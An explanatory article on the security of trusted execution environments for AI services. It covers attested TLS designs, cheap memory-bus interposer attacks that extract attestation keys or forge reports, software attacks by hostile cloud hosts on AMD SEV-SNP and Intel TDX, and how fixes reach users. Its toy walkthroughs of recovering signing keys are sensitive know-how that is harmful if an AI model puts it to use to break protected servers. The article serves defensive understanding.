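In TLS+RA, a design by Weinhold and colleagues, the TEE hashes the handshake messages together with the shared secret and has the hash signed as part of its report. In the relay attack above, the phone and the attacker shared the secret 12, while the genuine TEE received 17, chose 3 and computed 14. The hash in the report would not match the phone's, so the phone would reject the connection. If the attacker instead passed on the TEE's own number, 10, the hashes would match, but the attacker could not compute 14 and so could not read the question. A stolen signing key would not help the attacker in either case.

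TLS+RA attests during the handshake and still blocks the relay, which suggests that the missing secret is a bigger problem than the timing. Sardar co-wrote it with four of the five people who wrote the successor draft, so the two sides of the IETF dispute have already agreed on a design that avoids the flaw. Sardar and colleagues now argue that anything below level 3 is insufficient, because the client and server derive the level 2 key before the client has authenticated the server. However, the key that protects the question also comes from the shared secret, so an attacker who lacks the secret cannot read the question even at level 1. Level 3 adds agreement on the rest of the handshake, including which certificate the server presented.

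To implement TLS+RA, Weinhold and colleagues had to modify OpenSSL, because TLS libraries normally release exporters, which are values derived from a session's secrets, only after the handshake. They assume that an attacker has stolen either the TLS key or the attestation key, but not both, and they argue for the design's security without a machine-checked proof.

Attesting after the handshake can use an ordinary exporter. By then both sides have the key that protects the data, so level 3 becomes possible. Sardar's April slides list no known attacks on this approach, but that doesn't prove there are none.

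Sending the report after the handshake does not prevent impersonation if the report's contents stay the same. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) describes a system that works this way, available in preview on Google Cloud. Its report contains only a hash of the server's public key, and the server creates the report once and reuses it. The paper explains that a thief with the private key and a copy of the report can therefore impersonate the server. Its remedy is to keep the key in a more privileged part of the confidential virtual machine, where the serving software can request signatures but cannot read the key. A hacker who takes over that software can no longer steal the key, but can still request signatures while in control.

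*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied the H100) describes TLSLatch, a system that leaves the TLS software unchanged. A small program inside the confidential virtual machine watches the server's outgoing handshake messages. It records the server's public number, 10 in the example, confirms that it came from a live connection on that machine, and requests a report containing the number's hash. On the phone's side, another program holds back everything after the first message until it has checked the report against the number the phone received. An attacker who substitutes 8 fails the check, and one who passes on 10 cannot compute the shared secret.

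The hash in this design covers only a public number, but Sardar and colleagues say it must include a shared secret. Gu, Chen and colleagues prove that an attacker who has stolen only the certificate key cannot read the question through a relay. Their proof assumes that the watching program attests only to public numbers generated inside the TEE, and that the matching secrets stay there. Both assumptions depend on the kernel, the TLS library and the watching program. The proof does not cover resumed sessions.

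In tests on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor, TLSLatch added 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to a small request. The processor needed about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report, which limited the server to about 271 new connections a second with 64 requests in progress. A faster mode, which attests connections in batches, handled 2,894 a second, but the oldest connection in each batch waited more than four seconds on average to be confirmed. By then the patient's question would already have been sent, so this mode can only detect an impostor afterwards.

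A stolen session secret would still defeat both TLS+RA and TLSLatch, though each secret works for only one connection. Both designs also keep the ordinary certificate check, so an attacker trying to divert a connection needs the service's certificate key as well as a protected machine. An attacker who has that key and can read the memory of a genuine TEE running the approved program would pass every check in either design.

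## Laboratory attacks with physical access to the server

Attestation and attested TLS both rely on a genuine TEE to keep its keys secret and its memory intact. Between 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that break this assumption, each using an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots. All four require physical access to the server and control of its host software, but none requires expensive equipment, and the cheapest interposer cost less than 50 euros.

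### What server memory encryption gave up

Intel's first TEE technology, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The version for personal computers protected only a small area of memory. It encrypted that memory with an extra input that changed with every write, so storing the number 7 twice in the same place produced two unrelated ciphertexts. The processor also checked that the data it read back was the latest version.

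These protections require the processor to keep a version number for every 64-byte line of memory so that it can recognise old data. A terabyte holds about 17 billion lines, and 8-byte version numbers for them would fill about 137 gigabytes, far too much to keep inside the chip. They have to go in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replace them with old ones. The processor must therefore check them against further numbers, and so on up to a single value that never leaves the chip. One read of data can then require several more. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for restoring these protections on servers, reports that the overhead outweighed the benefits once the protected area grew beyond 256 megabytes.

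Intel gave up both guarantees when it redesigned SGX for servers to cover up to a terabyte of memory. Intel and AMD made the same trade-off in TDX and SEV-SNP. All three mix the physical address into the encryption, so the same data looks different at two addresses. But as long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this deterministic encryption as a major root cause of the attacks published in 2025.

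The other missing guarantee is freshness, because old data still decrypts correctly. Suppose a protected program keeps a list of software versions that may fetch the key to a model's weights. Engineers find a security hole in version 3, and the program overwrites that version's entry, changing "allowed" to "refused". If an attacker stops that write from reaching memory, the processor later decrypts the old entry, "allowed", and cannot tell that it is out of date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

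### How repeated ciphertext reveals a signing key

A repeated ciphertext is dangerous even though it doesn't give an attacker the encryption key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain why, using a lookup table of the kind that signing programs use to save time. A toy version can reuse the small numbers from the key exchange example, a prime of 23 and a base of 5.

Suppose the TEE's private signing key is 3. To sign a message, it picks a new one-time secret number, 6, and publishes the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. It then derives a number from the message's hash, say 5, and computes the signature:

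6 + (3 × 5) = 21

The 5 and the 21 are public. Anyone who also learns the one-time number, 6, can calculate the private key as (21 − 6) ÷ 5 = 3, so the one-time number must stay as secret as the key.

To compute 5⁶ quickly, the program splits 6 into two base-4 digits, 1 and 2, since 6 = 1 × 4 + 2. It first computes a table of the remainders of 5⁰, 5¹, 5² and 5³ modulo 23, which are 1, 5, 2 and 10. Suppose it writes these in turn to the same working slot in memory. An attacker watching the memory bus sees four ciphertexts, K, R, B and W. The attacker can't decrypt them but knows that every signing program of this type computes the table in the same order, so R must be the ciphertext for 5¹ and B the ciphertext for 5².

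For each secret digit, the program then copies the matching table entry into the same slot. The attacker sees R followed by B, so the digits are 1 and 2, the one-time number is 6 and the private key is 3. If the encryption had changed at every write, the second R would have looked like a new random value and revealed nothing.

The elliptic-curve signatures in real systems use much larger numbers and a different formula, but they have the same weakness. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by watching a single signing operation. They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code running in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. Constant-time code hides the secret from someone timing the program, but the values it writes to memory still depend on the secret.

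### Reading the memory bus: WireTap and TEE.fail

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that broke the confidentiality of a TEE by observing which memory addresses its program used, since the address lines are not encrypted. Chuang and colleagues write that earlier work put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000, which made the attack easy to dismiss as a problem for governments.

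WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, followed in 2025 and worked on DDR4, the older of the two memory types in current servers. Intel describes it as passive, meaning the interposer only reads memory traffic. The researchers built a dictionary matching ciphertexts to plain values, much as in the toy example, and could use it to obtain SGX attestation keys on third-generation Xeon processors.

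TEE.fail extended the attack to newer DDR5 memory in October 2025. Chuang and colleagues, from the same two universities and a private company, kept the cost under $1,000, mostly by buying outdated laboratory equipment second-hand. They tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 server processor. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

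AMD's Zen 5 server processors already had a partial defense called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops a hostile hypervisor from reading a protected machine's encrypted memory. It did not help against an interposer, which reads the same ciphertext directly from the bus.

The more damaging result was on Intel. Each Intel processor has a provisioning certification key, on which both SGX and TDX depend. Intel certifies this key, which is then used to certify the attestation key that signs reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. They could then certify their own attestation key and use any computer to sign any report they liked.

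An attacker therefore needs only one vulnerable machine, which can be their own. Guarding the data centre doesn't protect users whose phones accept a report from any genuine Intel processor, because the attacker can forge reports with a key extracted from a machine elsewhere.

The same method also extracts secrets from ordinary programs, so better protection for Intel's signing software would not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret, a blockchain network that relies on SGX for privacy. Without using the stolen Intel key, they extracted one computer's private key from its protected program and used it to obtain the master key shared by the whole network. An AI server's TLS key and the key that decrypts its weights also have to be in protected memory while the server uses them.

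### A chatbot that passes as protected

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues also broke two applications built on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX. One was a front end for a language model, and the other hosted notebooks for interactive programming. Both passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while they ran without any TEE protection.

The attack combined a forged report for the processor with a genuine report for a GPU in a different computer. If the patient asked such a chatbot about her antidepressant, the attack would go roughly as follows.

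1. The operator runs the chatbot on an ordinary, unprotected server.
2. The patient's phone sends a nonce and asks for proof. The operator writes a TDX report containing the nonce and the measurements the phone expects, then signs it with an attestation key that the stolen Intel key has certified.
3. The phone follows the certificates up to Intel's root and finds nothing wrong.
4. The phone asks for the GPU's report. The operator gets one from a protected GPU in another computer and passes it on. NVIDIA's signature on it is genuine.
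5. The phone accepts both reports and sends the question, which the operator can read and keep.

Only the processor's report can tie a GPU to the server that uses it, so attackers who forged that report removed the link without having to break the GPU.

Tying the report to the TLS session doesn't help here either. A relay attacker has to use whatever value the genuine TEE put in its report, but here the operator writes the report and can insert the secret of its own session with the phone. A model owner would be exposed in the same way, because a key service that accepted these reports would encrypt the key that decrypts the weights for the impostor.

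The risk is greatest where strangers supply the hardware. Chuang and colleagues note that many blockchain-related services are "permissionless", meaning any machine with a valid attestation can join, wherever it is. If an AI service buys capacity this way, the patient's question may go to a server in someone's home, with only attestation to protect it.

### Changing memory: Battering RAM and DDRop

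The other two attacks use active interposers, which interfere with the memory. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, appeared in 2025 and works on DDR4. The Hacker News (2025) explains that the device behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. A check at start-up would find nothing wrong. The attack gave read and write access to SGX-protected memory and also broke SEV-SNP. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros, and notes that Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, the team's related 2024 attack.

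DDR5 changed how commands reach the memory modules, which made this redirection impractical. De Meulemeester and colleagues, now with partners at ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, got around the change with DDRop, published in September 2026. Their interposer drops chosen writes without the processor detecting it, so the old contents stay in memory. The parts cost $159 per device when the team built ten, not counting development and assembly. An attacker needs brief physical access to the server only once and can do everything after that in software.

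On TDX, the researchers used the missing writes to interfere with the tables that control which memory each virtual machine can reach. The attacker's virtual machine could then reach any memory address on the server. The effect depends on which of TDX's two integrity modes the server uses.

The default mode, logical integrity, does not use cryptography to detect changes to memory. In this mode the researchers could read another customer's protected memory. They could also corrupt the setting that keeps a victim's virtual machine out of debug mode, which worked in half of the attempts. This let them copy the machine's memory as plain text. They then restored the setting, so the victim's attestation showed no trace of the attack. A chatbot running in a genuine, correctly attested TEE would be exposed to this attack.

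The stricter mode, cryptographic integrity, stores a 28-bit check value with every line of memory, according to Intel (2026). A random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. The check value depends on the virtual machine's encryption key, so the attacker can no longer tamper with a victim whose key is different. However, an old line stored with its old check value still passes, because the check does not depend on time.

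De Meulemeester and colleagues could therefore still forge a report in the stricter mode. They started a virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed a report containing the false measurement. TEE.fail depends on a stolen key, which Intel could in principle revoke, whereas DDRop forges the measurement without stealing a key, so the signature on the report is authentic.

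DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, though SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact there as more limited.

| Attack | Device and cost | Machines | Result | Effect of TDX's stricter mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Passive interposer, DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Extracted attestation keys | None expected, because the device changes nothing in memory |
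| Battering RAM (2025) | Active interposer, DDR4, under 50 euros | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, and AMD SEV-SNP | Read and altered protected memory | Intel says it helps against this type of attack |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Passive interposer, DDR5, under $1,000 with laboratory equipment | Fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 | Extracted Intel's certified key and forged reports; extracted signing keys on AMD | None expected, because the device changes nothing in memory |
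| DDRop (2026) | Active interposer, DDR5, $159 in parts | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP | Read victims' memory and forged reports on TDX | Protects victims' memory but does not stop the forged report |

Intel recommended the stricter mode in its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, but the mode could not have protected the machines those attacks broke. Intel lists it for fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which use DDR5, and Battering RAM works only on DDR4. The mode is more useful against DDRop, where it prevents the theft of data from a customer's running workload.

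### Is physical access out of scope?

Intel and AMD both responded that these attacks fall outside their threat models. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

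The vendors are right that they disclosed this limit. Intel traces its position to a paper its engineers published in 2021, well before anyone built these interposers. The paper has since been reissued as *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025). AMD's exclusion dates from 2020. A customer who read the documents carefully would have known that the protection assumed the server was in a guarded building.

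The researchers object that customers buy these products so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider". Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) similarly describes the purpose as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

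The argument for the exclusion has also weakened. AMD justified it in 2020 partly because tampering with a running memory bus took considerable resources. A device that does this now costs $159 in parts, so that reason no longer holds for a skilled attacker, although building the first device took a team of specialists. DDRop publishes the design, which spares others much of that work. AMD's other reason, that the attacker needs close access to the machine, still holds.

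The refusal to issue a CVE also has a practical consequence. For an ordinary flaw, Intel would downgrade the status of unpatched machines, and a phone that relies on Intel's verdict could detect the problem. In TEE.fail, the attack extracted the key from a fully updated machine, and no patch exists that would let Intel distinguish a safe machine from a compromised one. The patient's phone would need some other way to check the machine's surroundings.

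The exclusion of physical attacks matters little to a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers and other tenants, but it matters much more to a patient who wants to keep her question from the company that runs the servers. It also makes attestation nearly worthless as the only safeguard on hardware that strangers own.

### Stronger encryption and interposer detection

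The direct remedy is to restore the two guarantees at server scale. Encryption that changed with every write would defeat WireTap and TEE.fail, and a freshness check would defeat DDRop. An update cannot add either one to existing processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption engine through microcode, the low-level code it can update on chips already in use. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because Intel has discontinued the consumer version of SGX that had both guarantees. AMD's EPYC 9006 processors may be an exception, but it is unclear how far they protect against physical attacks.

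The interposer can be hard to detect. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory bus to suit old laboratory equipment, and an alert operator or a program inside the TEE might have noticed the slowdown. DDRop runs at the memory's normal speed, so it doesn't give that sign. Software checks are also limited in principle, because the device can behave normally until the check is over, as Battering RAM's does.

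Physical safeguards have a better chance of countering these attacks. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek et al., 2025) suggests having an outside party certify that the hardware is untampered and using sensors to detect physical access, and cites Apple as an example. These measures could catch a technician opening a server. But the operator normally installs the sensors and receives the alarms, so a user who distrusts the operator needs the outside party to be independent and to keep checking the hardware.

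### Proving who owns the machine

Since the attacks need physical access, a phone could refuse to use any machine that a trusted organisation does not physically control. Several schemes would let the phone check who controls a machine, and most rely on the unique identifier built into each processor.

In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation reads the identifier of every server it owns and signs a certificate for each one. A phone first checks the ordinary attestation report, then compares the identifier in the report or in the chip maker's certificate with the one the organisation signed. Suppose a cloud company has signed certificates for processors 101 to 500, and an attacker has processor 901 in a garage. The attacker can copy the company's published certificate for processor 101, but the attestation evidence will show 901.

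A stolen key alone doesn't get around this check. Intel's certificate for a key taken from processor 901 contains the number 901, so any report the attacker forges with that key carries the wrong identifier. The check therefore improves on plain attestation, which a key from any one processor can defeat.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
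| AMD's VLEK | AMD, which manages a secret for each registered cloud provider and certifies a signing key derived from it | AMD SEV-SNP | Intended for cloud providers, not other organisations |
| Intel's platform ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Tied to Intel's own attestation software |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that owns servers | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype, and tested only in emulation for Arm |
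| *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud provider, through a separate security module | Confidential virtual machines on a cloud provider's servers | Adds the security module to what users must trust |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, which keep a joint register | Any processor with a readable identifier | Registration is slow and costly |

*Proof of Cloud* (2025), by Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, proposes using a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that can sign statements about the computer it belongs to. The provider certifies the TPM, and the design links it to the protected virtual machine. Sakurai objects that TPMs have weaknesses of their own, some of which attackers can exploit without physical access. Sakurai also cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM's signed statement, while checking a TEE Anchor certificate added about 5 milliseconds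 on a TDX server. These figures measure different steps, and neither delay would matter much to someone waiting for a chatbot's answer.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a separate project that records which processors are at which physical locations. Members may have to witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each new entry. Sakurai considers this effort a drawback compared with TEE Anchor, which lets any organisation sign for its own machines without outside approval. The effort may benefit the patient, because she does not have to rely on the owner's word alone.

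Sakurai argues that proof of ownership also mitigates diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS, because it limits connections to machines where nobody can physically steal keys. This argument leaves out keys that leak through bugs in the server's own software, which Sardar and colleagues list among the ways to mount a relay attack.

### The insider

Proof of ownership stops an outsider using their own server, but it doesn't stop someone who works for the owner. If a technician at the cloud company attaches an interposer to processor 101, the phone still finds a valid report, a matching identifier and a genuine certificate from the company. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, and leaves physical security and purchasing to the organisation. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the parties this omits, including rogue technicians, administrators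 and contractors, anyone who tampers with the hardware during delivery, and authorities that compel access.

One insider could also undo the protection against outsiders. If the technician extracts the certification key from processor 101, they can use it anywhere to forge reports that carry the number 101. These reports will pass both the attestation check and the ownership check until the company revokes its certificate for that processor. TEE Anchor lets the company revoke the certificate without waiting for Intel, but the company first has to discover the theft, which may be difficult because the technician can read the key without altering anything.

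Machines are also exposed before and after the company owns them. A seller could extract a server's key before delivery, so Sakurai suggests that when a machine enters service, the company reset any identity data an attacker could abuse. When the company sells an old server, it has to revoke the server's certificate. Otherwise, the buyer gets a processor that is still listed and plenty of time to attack it.

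Who the insider works for also matters. If an AI company runs its own data centre and signs for its own machines, proof of ownership only confirms that the patient's question reached that company, and does not protect her from it. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for auditing proprietary software inside TEEs, faces the same problem. Its guarantees formally hold whoever hosts the machines, but because of TEE.fail it recommends a neutral host with no incentive to cheat either side. It suggests large cloud providers, whose buildings are tightly controlled and often at undisclosed locations.

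A chatbot company could follow this advice by renting protected servers from a cloud provider that has no interest in the medical questions, and having the patient's phone require that provider's signature. The company's staff would then have no physical access to the servers. The provider's staff would need both access to the rack and control of the host software to use any of the four attacks. A provider can assign these to different people, but the patient's phone cannot check that it has, and a court order to the provider could cover both.

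## Laboratory attacks by a hostile host without physical access

A hostile host can also attack a confidential virtual machine using only software. AMD and Intel both promise protection against such attacks, so they usually treat successful ones as flaws and publish fixes, which they declined to do for the interposer attacks. The attacker needs administrator rights over the server, which the operator always has and a hacker may gain remotely. Software attacks scale better than interposers because the same method can be run on every vulnerable server in the fleet.

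### AMD's page-ownership table

AMD's processors record who owns each page of memory in the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which is stored in ordinary memory. Once the table is complete, its own entries stop the hypervisor from changing it. The Platform Security Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, fills in the table when the server switches on SEV-SNP and has to protect it until it is complete. Since October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich have published several attacks on the way this processor reaches memory.

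*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) reports a gap in the barrier that keeps the ordinary processor cores away from the table during set-up. The barrier blocks writes to memory but does not cover the cores' caches. A hostile hypervisor can hold a write in a cache until the barrier is removed, and the write then reaches the finished table. One 8-byte write is enough, because the attacker aims it at the entry that protects all the others.

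A host that controls the table can alter each virtual machine's protected record, which contains the launch measurement and a setting that allows debugging. The host can then switch on debugging and read the patient's question, or replace the measurement so that the attestation report describes a program that isn't running. The attack succeeded every time and affected every processor generation that supports SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5).

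Fabricked followed in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it gave a malicious host full read and write access to protected memory, could forge attestation reports, and had a 100% success rate. The attack used the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the processor that carries data between cores, memory and devices. The researchers rerouted some of the security processor's writes so that they never reached the table, leaving it incomplete.

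Two related attacks from the same university also appeared in 2026. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor write values chosen by the attacker. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor lose track of the latest data in the main cores' caches, which let the attacker read and write the memory of a virtual machine that had passed attestation.

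Mior, the latest in the series, became public in November 2026. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) and needs a plug-in device such as a graphics card. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers redirected the security processor's writes into the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the correct ones. Start-up therefore finished without an error, although part of the real table had never been filled in.

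The team then switched on debugging for a virtual machine configured to forbid it, and read and changed the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. An operator could use the same method to pass off a chatbot that secretly logs questions as a harmless one. Tying the report to the TLS session would not help, just as it does not help against reports forged through an interposer.

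The researchers ran Mior on a single chip, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They had to modify the test server's BIOS so that it left the memory routes unlocked. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so an attacker is allowed to replace it. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable but couldn't test them because they had no such machine whose BIOS they could change.

AMD has issued fixes for the flaws, but *Mior* (2026) describes its method as corrupting the fabric's routing "yet again", and the researchers say the fix for Fabricked does not affect it. The trusted security processor reaches memory through hardware that an untrusted host helps to configure. Each patch closes one way of exploiting this, so further attacks of the same type would not be surprising.

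### Data left inside the processor

Skyfall, made public in the same week as Mior, reads data that the processor has decrypted for its own use and not cleared. It does not corrupt anything, and the attacker needs control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS.

In July 2025, AMD disclosed data leaks called Transient Scheduler Attacks. A processor's cache has several possible places, called ways, for each piece of data. To save time, the processor predicts the way from a short hash of the data's address and checks the full address afterwards. If two addresses have the same hash, the processor may briefly use the wrong data. It discards the result, but the timing of later steps can reveal something about that data.

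*SKYFALL*, a paper from ETH Zurich and Google, shows that the processor also computes this hash for physical addresses, which it uses when handling a protected machine's saved state. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor loads part of that state into the cache but skips the usual clean-up. The hypervisor can then read what remains through one of its own addresses with a matching hash.

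The team recovered a virtual machine's register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they changed the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, which a real attacker could not do. They say an attacker could instead use an existing technique to advance the victim a step at a time until the key appeared. The demonstration shows that the leak exists, but it makes stealing a key look easier than it would be in practice. For an AI service, the obvious target would be the key the processor must use to decrypt the model's weights when the server loads them.

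StackWarp, an earlier attack from the CISPA research centre in Germany, made a protected program malfunction by shifting its stack pointer, which tracks where the program stores temporary data. The hypervisor did this through an undocumented processor setting. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the team could run its own code inside the virtual machine and recover a 2,048-bit RSA signing key from one faulty signature.

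One bad signature can be enough because of a well-known weakness in how software computes RSA. The public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Signing software usually does the calculation separately for each prime and combines the halves. In a toy version with primes 3 and 11, the public numbers are 33 and the exponent 3. The correct signature on the number 2 is 29, because 29³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. If a fault spoils only the half that belongs to 11, the program might output 5 instead. Then

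5³ − 2 = 123

and the largest number that divides both 123 and 33 is 3, one of the secret primes.

AMD gave StackWarp a severity score of only 3.2 out of 10 on one scale and 4.6 on a newer one. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* shows that the scores are low because the scoring system marks a flaw down if the attacker needs high privileges, and because AMD counted no loss of confidentiality. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the RMPocalypse attack a score of 6.0, even though it breaks every guarantee of SEV-SNP. The scores make sense for ordinary servers, whose administrators can read everything anyway, but they are a poor guide for a customer who bought the protection to keep those administrators out.

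### When the target was the model's weights

Before Zen 5, the hypervisor could read the ciphertext of a protected machine's memory, though it could not decrypt it. Given time, a hostile host could therefore compile a dictionary of repeated ciphertexts, much as the interposer attacks do, without attaching any hardware.

HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, applied this idea to model weights. It targeted a neural network running inside a TEE on the processor, using the ciphertexts that the host could observe. This was a direct threat to companies that had placed their models on someone else's server.

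*Heracles* (2025) then showed that the host can create useful ciphertexts instead of waiting for them to appear. A hypervisor can have AMD's firmware move a protected page to another address, which re-encrypts the page in a predictable way. By moving pages around, the host can produce many encryptions of the same data and compare them.

AMD's optional Ciphertext Hiding stops the host from reading the ciphertext that both attacks rely on, but it does not protect against the others. Both Mior tests worked with the feature on because debugging mode gave the host the decrypted data. Skyfall reads data that the processor has already decrypted, so hiding the ciphertext should not stop it either.

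Serving a model from a protected GPU also shortens the weights' exposure, because they pass through the virtual machine's memory only while the server loads them.

None of the attacks described so far targets the GPU. An attacker who succeeds with one of them does not need to target it, because the virtual machine's memory also contains the secret used to derive the GPU's session keys.

### Intel TDX

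Intel's design avoids AMD's start-up problem because the TDX module, not a separate security processor, controls the private pages. But the module is complicated software and has had serious bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX from later server processors, leaving TDX as its main protection for such work.

The worst published bug was in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel in mid-2025. The reviewers had source code from Intel and a TDX server for live tests, and they used Google's Gemini model to help with the analysis. They found five flaws, one of which let the hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine.

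The main flaw was that the module checked a migrating machine's settings a moment before using them, so a host could change them in between to allow debugging. The host could then access the machine's entire decrypted state, according to researchers quoted by SecurityWeek. Migration can happen at any time, so a host could wait until the machine had passed attestation and received the patient's question or the weights key. A client that attests only at the start of a session would not detect the change.

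Intel (2026) released firmware updates for these migration flaws on 10 February. Nine months later, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. A machine-written summary of that report, also titled *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (OffSeq, 2026), places three of them in MigTD, the component that handles migration. At least one could allow an attacker to run code remotely. A service that never migrates its protected machines has good reason to leave migration off.

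Other attacks on TDX let the host observe the protected virtual machine without breaking into it. Single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the virtual machine after each instruction, makes small leaks much easier to read. Intel added a defence against it in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. *TDXploit* found a way to predict the defence's behaviour and single-step programs with more than 99.99% accuracy, which is higher than without the defence.

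Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used cache timing in *TDXRay* to track which parts of memory a protected machine accessed. The cache cannot hold the machine's line and the host's line for the same address at once, so the host can tell from a delay that one has displaced the other. The paper identifies language models that process users' prompts as a workload at risk. Splitting a prompt into tokens involves looking up fragments of text in a table, and the entries the program reads depend on what the user wrote.

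Intel replied in its *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's side-channel guidance. Like AMD's similar advice, this leaves prevention to the developers of tokenizers and serving programs, most of whom did not design them for a hostile host. Hornetz and colleagues also propose a hardware change that would let both lines stay in the cache.

Attack counts are a poor basis for ranking AMD and Intel, because they may depend more on who was looking than on which design is safer. One research group produced most of the AMD start-up attacks, and the worst TDX flaw was found in a review that Intel had supported.

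### How fixes reach a user

An attestation report also lists the versions of the processor's microcode and security firmware, so a verifier can refuse a machine whose versions are too old. For StackWarp, AMD tells verifiers to accept one type of Zen 5 server chip only if its microcode value is at least 51 in hexadecimal. If a server reported 50, the patient's phone should not send the question. AMD derives the key that signs the report partly from these version numbers, so a machine running old versions can't simply report newer ones.

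Before the fix takes effect, AMD must give new firmware to server makers, who build it into BIOS updates, and the operator must install those updates and restart the machines. The table shows how this process has gone for the recent attacks.

| Attack | Made public | Machines | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | AMD Zen 3, 4 and 5 | AMD released fixes the same month |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD EPYC 7003 to 9005 series | Microcode in July 2025, and firmware for server makers between June and December 2025 |
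| TDX migration flaw | February 2026 | Servers using affected TDX modules | Intel released firmware in the same month |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD EPYC | Google Cloud says it has applied a mitigation |
| Mior | November 2026 | Tested on one Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected | Security firmware dated 12 August, and platform firmware due in December |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD EPYC | Microcode dated 12 August, and platform firmware due in November |

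The planned platform firmware for Mior comes after the attack became public, so an operator that relies on its server maker's update is exposed in the meantime. Verifiers can also be late to require a fix. AMD published its StackWarp bulletin on 15 January 2026 but did not add the minimum values for attestation until 27 February. For six weeks, the bulletin described the flaw but did not list the values a verifier should require.

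AMD now seems to be making this easier by listing the attestation values beside the fixes in its May bulletin (AMD, 2026). Somebody still has to copy them into the verifier's policy. The timing is awkward because a phone that requires the newest version on the first day may find no server it can accept, while one that allows a few weeks' grace will connect to vulnerable machines in the meantime.

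Cloud customers often see only the provider's announcement of a fix. Google Cloud announced in its *Security bulletins* that it had dealt with Fabricked and that "No customer action is needed". That is good news for customers worried about other tenants or hackers, but those who want protection from the provider itself need to see the fix reflected in the attestation report.

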